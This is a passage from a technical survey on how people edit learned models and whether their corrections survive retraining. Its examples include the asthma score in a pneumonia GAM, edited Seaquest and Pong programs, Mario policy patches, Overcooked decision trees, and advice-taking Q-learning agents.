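A larger follow-up by Compton, Preston and colleagues, *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, had less reassuring results. They replaced the human with a simulated expert, a set of machine-learned rules that supplied the conditions for each correction, and ran 21,822 thyroid cases through a system that began with no rules. Needless warnings fell to about 15% of cases, but the program failed to flag 8% of the errors. The 8% figure assumes somebody corrects every error, flagged or not. When the simulated expert corrected only flagged errors, as would happen if people relied on the warnings,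 the program missed 14%. Errors were rare, so the missed ones still amounted to only 0.4% of cases.

The program missed 19% of errors in a set of chess endgames and 28% in tic-tac-toe, where the value of one square means little without the others. Compton and colleagues examined 47 of the missed thyroid errors and found that nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal value may not matter, but several together can change the diagnosis. The program gave no warning because each individual value had occurred before on the same path.

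Compton and colleagues attribute the perfect score in the first study to the human expert, who wrote better rules than the simulated one. The program in that study also flagged far more cases, which may have helped it catch errors regardless of the quality of its rules. The first study's records included many attributes unrelated to thyroid disease, and these caused most of the needless warnings. The expert said that such warnings were easy to dismiss and that rules could have prevented them. For instance, a TSH value higher than any seen before is no reason to doubt a diagnosis of hypothyroidism, because higher TSH indicates a more severe case. The researchers proposed a second set of ripple-down rules to withdraw warnings like this one, but had not tested it.

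## Doctors editing a pneumonia risk model

A pathologist can see that a laboratory comment is wrong, but nobody can tell from one pneumonia patient whether a model's estimate of an 8% risk of death is right. People who correct such models therefore look for mistakes in the model itself, and the best-known example concerns asthma.

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died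 less often than pneumonia patients in general. But if hospitals followed the rule and treated asthma patients as outpatients, those patients would lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They knew ways to fix the asthma pattern in a neural network too, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about, for instance for pregnant women, who may also receive more intensive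 care.

### One curve per feature

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of these datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features (inputs such as age or heart rate), and fitted a generalized additive model. This kind of model adds up one learned curve per feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The intercept β₀ is the same for everyone, and each curve f turns the value of one feature into a score. Training shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive score therefore raises the predicted risk and a negative score lowers it.

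The curves come from boosting, which adds thousands of small decision trees, each correcting a little of the remaining error. Every tree uses only one feature, so the trees for age add up to a single age curve made of flat steps, or bins. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, compare such a curve to a lookup table that stores a score for each range of values. Doctors edit the model by changing these scores.

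Suppose a 75-year-old has a 10% predicted risk of death, and an editor lowers the score for ages 74 to 76 by 0.3. The patient's log-odds fall from ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 to −2.497, so the new predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^2.497), or about 7.6%. The edit multiplies the predicted odds of death by e^−0.3, or about 0.74, for everyone in that age range, but the change in percentage points depends on a patient's other features.

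| Risk before the edit | Risk after the edit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 42.6% |

The prediction for an 80-year-old stays exactly the same because no number in the sum has changed. The model's structure guarantees that editing the bin doesn't affect patients outside it, so this doesn't need a test. The only exception is if the editor also changes the intercept, for example to restore the model's average score. If 5% of patients are in the bin, that means adding 0.015 to everybody's score, which would move the 80-year-old from, say, 10% to 10.1%.

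### Editing a curve in GAM Changer

GAM Changer is a program that lets people make such edits without writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues described a prototype in *GAM CHANGER* (2021) and reported the program's use by doctors and data scientists in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). The user sees one curve at a time and draws a box around the part to change. The user can then drag the selected scores up or down, join the two ends with a straight line, copy the score of a neighbouring bin, set the scores to zero, or make the curve rise or fall steadily.

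The last of these uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve to the original that never falls, giving more weight to bins with more patients. If four equally full bins have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the second and third are in the wrong order, so both become 0.3. If the second bin has three times as many patients as the third, both become 0.35. A straight line from 0.1 to 0.5 would also never fall, but it could erase a plateau that has a medical explanation.

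Two physicians on the research team used the program to correct a pneumonia model built from Caruana's data and a sepsis model built from the records of 26,564 children. The table lists their main edits.

| Model and feature | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, age over 100 | Risk drops to that of people about 30 years younger | Copy the score of slightly younger patients | Very few patients, and no good evidence that the drop is real |
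| Pneumonia, age 81 to 87 | Risk jumps between 86 and 87 | Straight line | Patients just below the jump might miss care |
| Pneumonia, asthma | Score of −0.2 | Set to 0 | Intensive care explains the low death rate |
| Sepsis, temperature near 96°F | Peak in risk | Straight line | No physiological reason why 96°F is worse than 95°F |
| Sepsis, temperature 103–104°F | Small dip in risk | Flatten | Doctors may delay treatment to see whether the fever responds to medicine |
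| Sepsis, fast breathing | Risk goes up and down | Force to rise | Faster breathing should not lower the risk |
| Sepsis, very low blood pressure | Risk falls as pressure falls | Raise to the level of the nearby peak | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

The asthma edit raises an asthma patient's predicted risk only from 10% to about 12%. But Caruana and colleagues state that asthma patients have a much higher risk than others if they aren't hospitalized. Researchers can't tell from the data how much higher, because so many of these patients received intensive care. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and recommend further experiments to determine whether the score needs to go up.

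While the user edits, one panel shows accuracy, AUC and the numbers of false positives and false negatives. It can show these for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. The age edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two extra false positives. A second panel compares the affected patients with everyone else on each feature. In this comparison, the 28 were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

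However, accuracy on existing data is a poor way to judge the asthma edit. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the edit can make predictions about them worse even if it makes admission decisions safer. Wang and colleagues treat this accuracy as secondary and planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. Their 2022 results show that doctors could find and change patterns they disagreed with, but include no data on whether patients benefited.

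Every edit goes into a history modelled on Git, the system programmers use to track code changes. Each entry contains a copy of the model's scores, a timestamp, an identifier and a message in which the user can explain the change. The prototype's example message for an asthma edit reads "Conservative way to fix the wrong risk score of having asthma". Users can return to any earlier version or discard an edit, but they must confirm every edit before saving the model.

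### Who should be allowed to edit

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. All seven gave the program the top mark for enjoyment, but they were probably a receptive group, since they had volunteered through the web page of the software library behind it and had all built additive models before.

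The participants disagreed about when to edit. One preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns, because this felt more "objective". Another worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", but liked the edit history as a reference for auditors. Retraining may not avoid this problem. The participant who favoured it trained several models with different settings and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends. That choice also involves human judgement about what the curves should look like, and it can leave less of a record than an edit.

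The participants also disagreed about one curve in a lending model. The score for repaying a loan rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, and fell above 8%. Five participants thought the initial rise made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of these five raised the score for low debt anyway, one so that the curve would only fall and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern but smoothed it, and a fourth wouldn't raise the scores without asking finance experts. Their choices would have produced several different lending models from the same data and tool.

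The edit history shows such choices, but somebody still has to review them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GAM Changer can't stop a user from adding harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions. They call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edits.

### Interaction terms and correlated features

The simple sum leaves out effects that depend on two features at once, so Caruana and colleagues added interaction terms, each scoring a combination of two features. Adding 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, including age with cancer, raised AUC slightly, from 0.854 to 0.857. In the age and cancer term, risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients and declines with age.

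Forcing the age curve to rise steadily doesn't change the interaction term for age and cancer. If the curve rises by 0.1 between two ages while the interaction term for cancer patients falls by 0.3, their predicted risk still falls. The documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* in InterpretML, a widely used library for these models, warns that its function for making a curve monotone (always rising or always falling) doesn't change interaction terms. If the whole model has to be monotone in a feature, the documentation advises removing every interaction that involves that feature.

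In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje edited both the single-variable curves and the interaction terms of a model that predicted where the ground had shifted sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model gave a lower score to sites with very shallow groundwater, although wet soil should make such movement more likely. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had moved at two of them. The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the river, along with the parts of three interaction terms that differed most from their expectations.

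Accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and false positives rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of sites. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site near the river, the score for the interaction between distance and shaking went from −3.7 to +3.2, which multiplies the predicted odds of ground movement by about 1,000. The ground there had not moved, so the original model was right. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that soil type, which the model doesn't include, explains such sites, and that the original model compensated with physically wrong scores. The edited model may do better in other earthquakes, but they tested it only on this one.

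Correlated features cause a different problem, because a pattern may be spread over several curves. In the pneumonia model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was the reason, as with asthma. Setting the asthma score to zero doesn't change those two curves, so an asthma patient who also has chronic lung disease would still get a lower risk score because of the lung disease.

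### Refitting the model

If someone refits the model to the same data, the old asthma curve should come back. Fitting selects the curves that best match the recorded deaths, and the records still include asthma patients who survived because of intensive care. The edit changes neither the data nor the loss. This prediction rests on how fitting works, because there seems to be no published experiment that refits an edited additive model and compares the curves. The history of the pneumonia data supports it, since rule learning and logistic regression found the asthma pattern in the 1990s and Caruana's additive model found it again two decades later.

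Continuing to boost from the edited model should have the same result, but more gradually. With the asthma score at zero, the model predicts more deaths among asthma patients than the data contain, so each new asthma tree pushes the score back down. If each tree closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, the edit decays exponentially with the number of trees, much as a weight edit can under gradient descent.

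An editor can keep the edit by imposing it as a constraint during fitting. The constraint is that having asthma may not lower the predicted risk, and boosting rejects any split that would violate it. The asthma score would otherwise be negative, so the curve stays flat, which reproduces the doctors' edit. An editor who wanted a positive score would need to set a lower limit on the curve instead. *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) presents a method for fitting smooth additive models with upper and lower limits on each curve.

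Constraints can fail when features are correlated. In Garve's *Monotone models*, a public discussion between users and developers of InterpretML, Caruana gives the example of a dataset with the same feature twice. Garve had tried this without a constraint and found that the software split the effect equally between the copies. The table applies the example to asthma, assuming the total effect in the data is −0.2.

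| Method | First copy | Second copy | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Set the first copy to zero after fitting | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Constrain the first copy during fitting | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Constrain both copies during fitting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constraining one of two identical features during fitting leaves the predictions unchanged, although the constrained curve looks correct. Editing that feature's curve after fitting at least removes half of the effect. Real features are rarely exact copies, but chronic lung disease or wheezing could take over part of the asthma effect in the same way, whether the editor constrains asthma or removes it from the data and refits. InterpretML's developers therefore generally recommend editing after fitting, except for systems known to be monotone, such as some physical ones. Caruana also thinks constraints during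 fitting are best when every feature needs one, as some regulated companies require.

Recent tests suggest that constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. *dnamite* (2025), which presents software for additive models built from neural networks, reports an AUC of 0.8484 with monotone constraints and 0.8521 without them in an example with patient data. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that constraints reduced accuracy modestly, and often negligibly, in models that predict loan defaults.

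Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, provide the closest evidence on refitting, though they used boosted trees that aren't additive in single features. They surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, such as tumour stage, that should only lower a prostate cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years. An unconstrained model trained on 68,345 patients broke this expectation, even for feature values with plenty of data. A constrained model met it, and both models had an AUC of 0.77. When they trained both versions on random samples of increasing size, the difference between the models' predictions shrank at first and then levelled off. Refitting on more data of the same kind is therefore unlikely to make the clinicians' correction by itself.

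These small losses in accuracy are not entirely reassuring. A constraint may barely reduce accuracy because it removes only noise, or because correlated features restore the forbidden pattern. Correlated features can't fully explain Vallon and colleagues' result, since their constrained and unconstrained models still made different predictions. Part of the reason Hsiao's edits reduced accuracy more may be that the other curves stayed fixed, whereas fitting under a constraint lets them adjust.

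The alternative is to repeat the edit after every refit. For some edits this is easy to automate. InterpretML's function can find the closest monotone curve in any new fit, and an editor can exclude an unwanted interaction from later fits. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly proposes that engineers first train a full model and then prune or extend it on expert advice. Copying old scores from GAM Changer's history is riskier. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing features changes the curves of correlated features when the model is retrained, so an old score may be wrong in the new model. The message stored with the edit may be more useful than the scores, because an editor can apply "asthma should not lower the risk" to any new set of curves.

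## Rewriting the learned policy of a game-playing agent

When a doctor changes the asthma score in a pneumonia model, the predictions for patients without asthma stay the same. The effects of editing a game-playing agent aren't confined in this way, because each action changes what the agent faces next. If a new line makes a submarine surface, the rest of the policy has to act in positions that may have been rare before the edit, so a person can understand what the line does and still not know how the game will go.

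### Turning a network into a program

Few people could find where to put such a line in a neural network, so Kohler and colleagues first turn the network into a program with a method called INTERPRETER. A separate tool reads the positions of the game's objects from memory, so INTERPRETER works from a list of coordinates rather than pixels. It drops coordinates that never change, which cuts the list for Seaquest from 172 numbers to 54, then adds the difference between every pair of those left. A difference can show, for instance, how far the ball is above the paddle. Decision trees that tested only single coordinates scored far below the networks in the Atari games.

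After the first round of fitting, the latest tree plays the game, and the network only supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The next tree therefore learns what to do in situations that the earlier tree's mistakes led to. The user limits the number of leaves, which are the end points where the tree gives an action. After converting the best tree into code, INTERPRETER merges redundant branches. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games.

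### The edits to Seaquest and Pong

Kohler and colleagues looked at which inputs mattered most to the Seaquest agent and found that rescuing divers did not feature among them. When they watched it play, it fought sharks instead. They raised the share of cases with a rescue to 98.5% by adding this instruction at the start of a 32-node program:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

Kohler and colleagues present this short instruction as a correction for divers already on board, but it tests the horizontal coordinate of an object called diver_0. They don't explain how that coordinate shows that the submarine has picked anyone up, so anyone adapting the edit would have to find out first.

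Because the instruction comes first, the program skips all its other tests whenever the condition holds. In the printed program, 11 of the 13 original return statements fire a missile as well as moving the submarine. Plain "UP" only moves it, so the submarine neither shoots nor dodges sideways on its way to the surface. This could easily lower the score or shorten the game, but Kohler and colleagues report only the share of cases with a rescue. Their appendix includes the full edited program but not its score, the number of divers it saved or how long it survived.

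The Pong edit is smaller: Kohler and colleagues changed only one of the program's six tests, replacing the opponent's vertical position (`Enemy.y`) with the ball's (`Ball.y`). The original test used the wrong position, but this hardly matters in ordinary games, because the opponent follows the ball so closely that the two positions are 99.9% correlated. Many learned policies fail in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The edited program played about as well as before in the ordinary game and avoided the drop in performance in the modified one, although Kohler and colleagues show these results only in a chart.

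The correlation also explains why the Pong edit had little effect on ordinary play. The old and new tests compare almost identical numbers with the same threshold, so nearly every state still leads to the same action. The Seaquest edit changes what the agent does in common situations, so it needs much broader testing.

### What a test should cover

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) rerun a tree policy after every simplification and measure its return, the total reward it collects. They keep and record an edit only if it passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new return isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This suits pruning, which should leave the agent's play unchanged. But the test might reject the Seaquest edit for the wrong reason, because a submarine that surfaces with divers has less time to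 score. When the score itself is flawed, an editor should still measure the loss in return, but can't rely on it to decide whether to keep the edit.

The length of the test matters too. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) tests a language model's edits to programs for the game Craftax at three scopes. Two of the tests start from a saved position. One uses the edited routine once and then returns to the old program, and the other keeps the new program running. The third starts the new program in a fresh game. In Seaquest, one trip to the surface might take very little time, but surfacing for every diver could take up most of the game, which only the longer tests would show.

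Some edits change only a program's estimate of its situation. Until a decision uses that estimate, the old and new versions play identically, so a tester only needs to compare how accurate their estimates are.

### Patches for selected states

Kohler and colleagues had to know what code to write, whereas *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets players describe a correction and works out the details in a few seconds of training. Its bot plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros*. The player pauses the game where the bot starts to go wrong and can ask why it didn't take some other action. The player then fills in a template with the relevant features of the situation, a better action, and a goal such as killing an enemy.

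The system builds a small practice area that fits this description. The bot first takes the suggested action there for a fixed number of steps. It then follows its old policy with probability 1 − ψ and acts at random with probability ψ, which starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 after each failure. The bot earns a reward only for reaching the chosen goal. Practice stops once the bot has reached the goal three times or failed too often. The system then computes a new policy from this experience and copies it over the old one in every state that has the selected features. The process takes about 5 to 30 seconds.

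The number of situations a patch affects therefore depends on which features it specifies. The bot describes each moment by nine squares of terrain with three possible values each, six yes-or-no variables, and the horizontal and vertical distances to the nearest enemy, with seven values each. There are 3⁹ × 2⁶ × 7², or about 62 million, combinations, though many can't occur in the game. A patch that specifies only the two distances applies to about 1.3 million of them, regardless of terrain. Specifying one terrain square as well reduces this to about 420,000.

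Wide patches can overwrite each other. Two of Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's example corrections refer to the same pair of enemy distances, but one has Mario jump right to kill the enemy and the other has him make a fast jump right to get ahead. If a player applied both without specifying anything else, the later patch would replace the earlier one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that contradictory patches can cause unwanted behaviour and suggest letting players choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place. They don't describe any check against earlier corrections like the one cornerstone cases provide in ripple-down rules.

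They tested the system with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, on a level designed to make the bot fail at three points. Twelve of them got the bot through the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted, partly because the bot's description of the game left out things they cared about.

For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new bots with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours. Two of these bots still had all three faults. The other six had only one, which made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him. The researchers suspect that this fault came from an inaccurate model of how the game responds to actions, which a new reward wouldn't correct. They give no results for patched bots on the level where the original bot trained, so the patches may have had unnoticed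 side effects there.

### Editing a teammate in Overcooked

A policy can also need changing because it doesn't suit the person working with it. In the game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who put ingredients on a counter for a neural agent to pick up. The agent froze for most of the game and the team scored 0. When the person gave up this plan and the two worked separately, they scored 40.

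Paleja and colleagues wanted players to be able to change such a partner, so they trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. Each tree tests simple facts about the kitchen, such as what each player is holding, and its leaves give probabilities for actions like fetching an onion. Each tree started training with 256 leaves, but after the researchers pruned redundant and unreachable branches, the tree for one kitchen had two leaves and the other had three.

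Fifty people took part, in five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens and tried to score as high as possible in the fourth. In Forced Coordination, a barrier makes the players pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, they can work alone, but a soup with mixed ingredients earns 50 points and an ordinary one only 30. One group played with a neural network that had trained with many different partners. The table compares the other groups' fourth-round scores with that group's.

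| Group | Between rounds | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Participants changed the tree | Lower | No significant difference |
| Automatic updating | The agent trained for five minutes with a model of the participant's play, then showed its tree | No significant difference | Lower |
| Viewing alone | Participants saw the unchanged tree | Lower | Lower |
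| Hidden tree | Participants saw nothing | Lower | Lower |

The automatic updating result in Forced Coordination narrowly missed significance, and when Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best round instead, the neural agent's group did better there too. But the neural agent had an advantage from the start, scoring 403 in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration with simulated partners, while the trees scored 315 and 171.

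Comparing editing with viewing alone is fairer, because both groups started with the same tree. Editing led to significantly higher fourth-round scores in Optional Collaboration but not in Forced Coordination. Scores in Optional Collaboration also improved significantly over the four rounds, both with editing and with automatic updating. No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination, where the editors' scores fell after the first round before recovering. Seeing the tree gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it, so in this study a readable policy helped people only when they or an automatic update could also change it.

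Editing suited some people much better than others. In Forced Coordination, several editors beat the neural group's highest score in the third and fourth rounds, even though editors did worse overall. In Optional Collaboration, participants who knew decision trees well improved more. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that editing was as good as the neural agent.

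All five groups scored well below a simple collaborative strategy in Optional Collaboration. Paleja and colleagues had written two pairs of rule-following programs for this kitchen. The pair that shared ingredients scored 408, and the pair that worked separately scored 306. The comparison is a little unfair to the human teams, since both programs in a pair follow the same plan and neither has to adapt to a person. Still, training had not produced a strategy that the researchers could write as fixed rules.

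### Readable policies and high scores

The Overcooked trees were easy to edit partly because they were tiny, but a small tree can't represent every good policy. INTERPRETER's programs failed to control two of the simulated robots Kohler and colleagues tried them on. In the game Tennis, no program with up to 64 nodes matched the network. The researchers then distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net the agent could be on, and together these did better than one 64-node program. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, found that no single type of policy gives the best balance of readability and performance across tasks.

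Editing can recover some of the performance that a readable policy loses. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to search for programs that move an agent around a grid and handle markers. They then asked three people to improve three of the weaker programs, with 30 minutes for each. The participants could program but didn't know the language the programs were written in. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and the neural network saw the whole grid.

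| Task | Neural network | Program before editing | After up to 3 edits | After up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With five edits, the Harvester program performed almost as well as the network. Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five, but most of that comes from FourCorner, where the program started so low. Participants also made the five-edit versions first, so they had already practised before making the three-edit versions. The interface showed them the score after every change, which helps when the score measures what people want but would not have revealed a fault like the one in Seaquest.

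Researchers can sometimes edit the network and keep its performance. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) describes an edit to a network with about 3.35 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm. When told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot usually dropped the cube too early. It did much better when the instruction mentioned the bowl after each object. Abbas and Seraj calculated a change to the weights that makes the network process the original wording much as it processes the clearer one. On 128 starting positions not used to develop the edit, the change fixed 81 attempts and broke 2, raising successes from 27 to 106.

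The same edit improved performance on two of 15 other tasks and had no significant effect on the remaining 13. Small side effects would be hard to detect because about a third of the outcomes changed when Abbas and Seraj ran the same policy twice from identical starts. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it could therefore show repairs and damage that the edit did not cause.

The method also requires an input that already produces the right behaviour. Abbas and Seraj found that edits didn't help with other kinds of failure, such as a grasp that the robot had never learned. A network trained on Seaquest's score may likewise never have learned to bring divers up, which would leave an editor with nothing to copy. In a program, by contrast, a person can write the missing instruction.

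### Distilling or training again

Distilling the Seaquest network again should bring the fault back, because the network never learned to rescue divers. This is an inference from how INTERPRETER works; Kohler and colleagues don't report trying it. A larger tree or more data wouldn't fix the fault, because either would only make the tree copy the network more closely.

Starting from the edited program wouldn't solve this. It would bring the submarine to the surface more often, so the data would include more of those states, but the tree would still learn the network's action for each one. To keep the correction, an editor could change the recorded action to "UP" wherever the condition holds, or add the instruction again after fitting the tree. Advice or a new reward during training could instead teach the network to rescue divers, and later programs would copy that behaviour.

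The Seaquest instruction is easy to add again because it sits above the tree and doesn't depend on its branches. The Pong edit may be harder to repeat because it changed a test inside the tree, and the next version may not contain that test. The opponent and the ball move together so closely that a newly fitted tree could test either position, almost by chance. An editor could search each new program for `Enemy.y`, or remove the opponent's position from the inputs before fitting.

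The Mario patches would probably disappear too if someone recomputed the whole policy from the original model and rewards. Each patch overwrites the policy in certain states without changing the rewards that produced it.

*Editable XAI* (2026) combines editing with further training, but for prediction rather than game playing. The user edits a decision tree, training adjusts the neural network behind it, and the system distils a new tree from the adjusted network. In one mode, only the tree's thresholds can change, for example from 5 to 5.5. In the other, its structure can change too. Users can lock a threshold they have edited, but its effect may still change, because training can alter unlocked thresholds higher up the tree and so change which cases reach the locked one.

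The Overcooked trees could also be trained further after a person edits them, since reinforcement learning produced them. Paleja and colleagues tested editing and automatic updating in separate groups, so their results don't show how further training would affect edits. Their updating procedure kept a new tree only if it scored better with a simulated version of the participant. Such a check would protect the team's score, but it could discard an edit that someone made because they preferred to work that way.

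## Corrections to agents that keep learning: advice and reward patches

Researchers were already combining hand edits with further training in the 1990s. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a person watch an agent and send it instructions at any point in its training. Their program wrote each instruction into the agent's network, and ordinary reinforcement learning then refined it.

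Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward instead of the agent. They lower the reward around situations that a checker has flagged, and the agent learns new behaviour through training. Unlike advice, which works at once but leaves the agent's incentives unchanged, a reward patch has no effect until the agent trains on it. Training then reinforces the correction, at least in principle.

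### Turning a rule into part of a network

Maclin and Shavlik's agent uses Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in the current situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A neural network computes these estimates from a description of the agent's surroundings, with one output per action.

Kiran Nandivada's course slides on an early version of the work, *Lecture 11* (2000), give this example of advice: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. The program adds a hidden unit, A, linked to the inputs for the enemy and the obstacle, and sets the weights so that A switches on only when both conditions hold. It also links A to the output for moving east, so that A raises the estimate for that move. Another unit, B, receives a copy of the previous step's activity. B switches on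 if the plan has started and the agent has just moved east, and it raises the estimate for moving north.

Suppose each condition contributes 4 to unit A when it holds, and A subtracts a threshold of 6 and passes the result, x, through 1/(1 + e^−x). A then outputs 0.88 when both conditions are true (x = 2) and 0.12 when only one is (x = −2). If the link from A to "move east" has a weight of 1, the advice raises the estimate by 0.88 in the intended situation and by 0.12 when only the enemy or only the obstacle is there. The condition is therefore slightly soft, unlike the added line in the Seaquest program.

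Training can then change all of these weights. After each move, Q-learning compares its estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Suppose moving east is really worth 0.6 and the best alternative is worth 1. The advice raises the estimate for moving east to 1.48, so the agent moves east, and each update lowers the estimate toward 0.6. If only the link from A changes, at a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies the excess over 0.6 by 1 − 0.1 × 0.88², or about 0.92. This is the factor in the decay formula, with 0.88² as the curvature. After ten moves the estimate drops below 1, and the agent stops following the advice.

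### Results with helpful advice

The most detailed results available come from the conference version, Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994). Steve Gustafson's *Paper Review #5* (2000) describes the test world as a seven-by-seven grid in which the agent collected rewards, avoided obstacles and fled from enemies, which it could also kill. An episode ended after 500 steps or when an enemy caught the agent. Agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. The comparison agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. The table gives Nandivada's figures.

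| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminate enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The advice about enemies nearly tripled captures, and the advice for surrounded agents produced the longest survival. Both effects were still present after 2,000 more episodes of training, which is good retention compared with most edits. But all four pieces of advice also raised the total reward, so the agent had no incentive to unlearn them.

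Agents converged to about the same reward whether they received the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. In the 1996 experiments, Maclin and Shavlik found that a second round of advice could bring further gains, and that their method beat a simpler way of using advice. Gustafson doubted that the method reduced the training needed, since the units it adds need training too.

In later work, good advice mostly saved time. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, a paper that Maclin and Shavlik co-wrote, treated advice as a preference to weigh against experience. Their learner minimises

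model size + C × misfit to the data + µ × misfit to the advice

so a larger µ makes it follow the advice more closely. They advised simulated footballers to shoot when close to the goal and at a wide enough angle from the goalkeeper. The advised players scored significantly more often until about 1,750 training games. After that the others caught up, and both groups scored in roughly half their games.

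### Why a learner can discard a safety correction

Maclin and Shavlik had no separate check on the quality of advice. They relied on training to "wash out" bad advice, as Nandivada puts it. In *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) tested whether a different learner could recover from bad advice in a Mario game. Their agent follows each piece of advice a set number of times and then relies on its own experience. After 400 trials with deliberately harmful advice, Mario fell into chasms 34% of the time, the same rate as with no advice. With the best advice, the rate was 16%.

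This is reassuring if the advice is wrong and the reward is right. In Seaquest, the reward was wrong. If somebody rightly advised a learning agent to surface with its divers, the advice would raise the estimated value of surfacing, and Q-learning would then lower it as if correcting an error. The update uses only the reward and the network's own estimates, so it can't distinguish a mistaken instruction from a safety rule that the reward doesn't support. The better an agent is at recovering from bad advice, the faster it should lose such a rule. Neither of Maclin and Shavlik's papers seems to have tested advice of this kind, but the conclusion follows from how the updates work.

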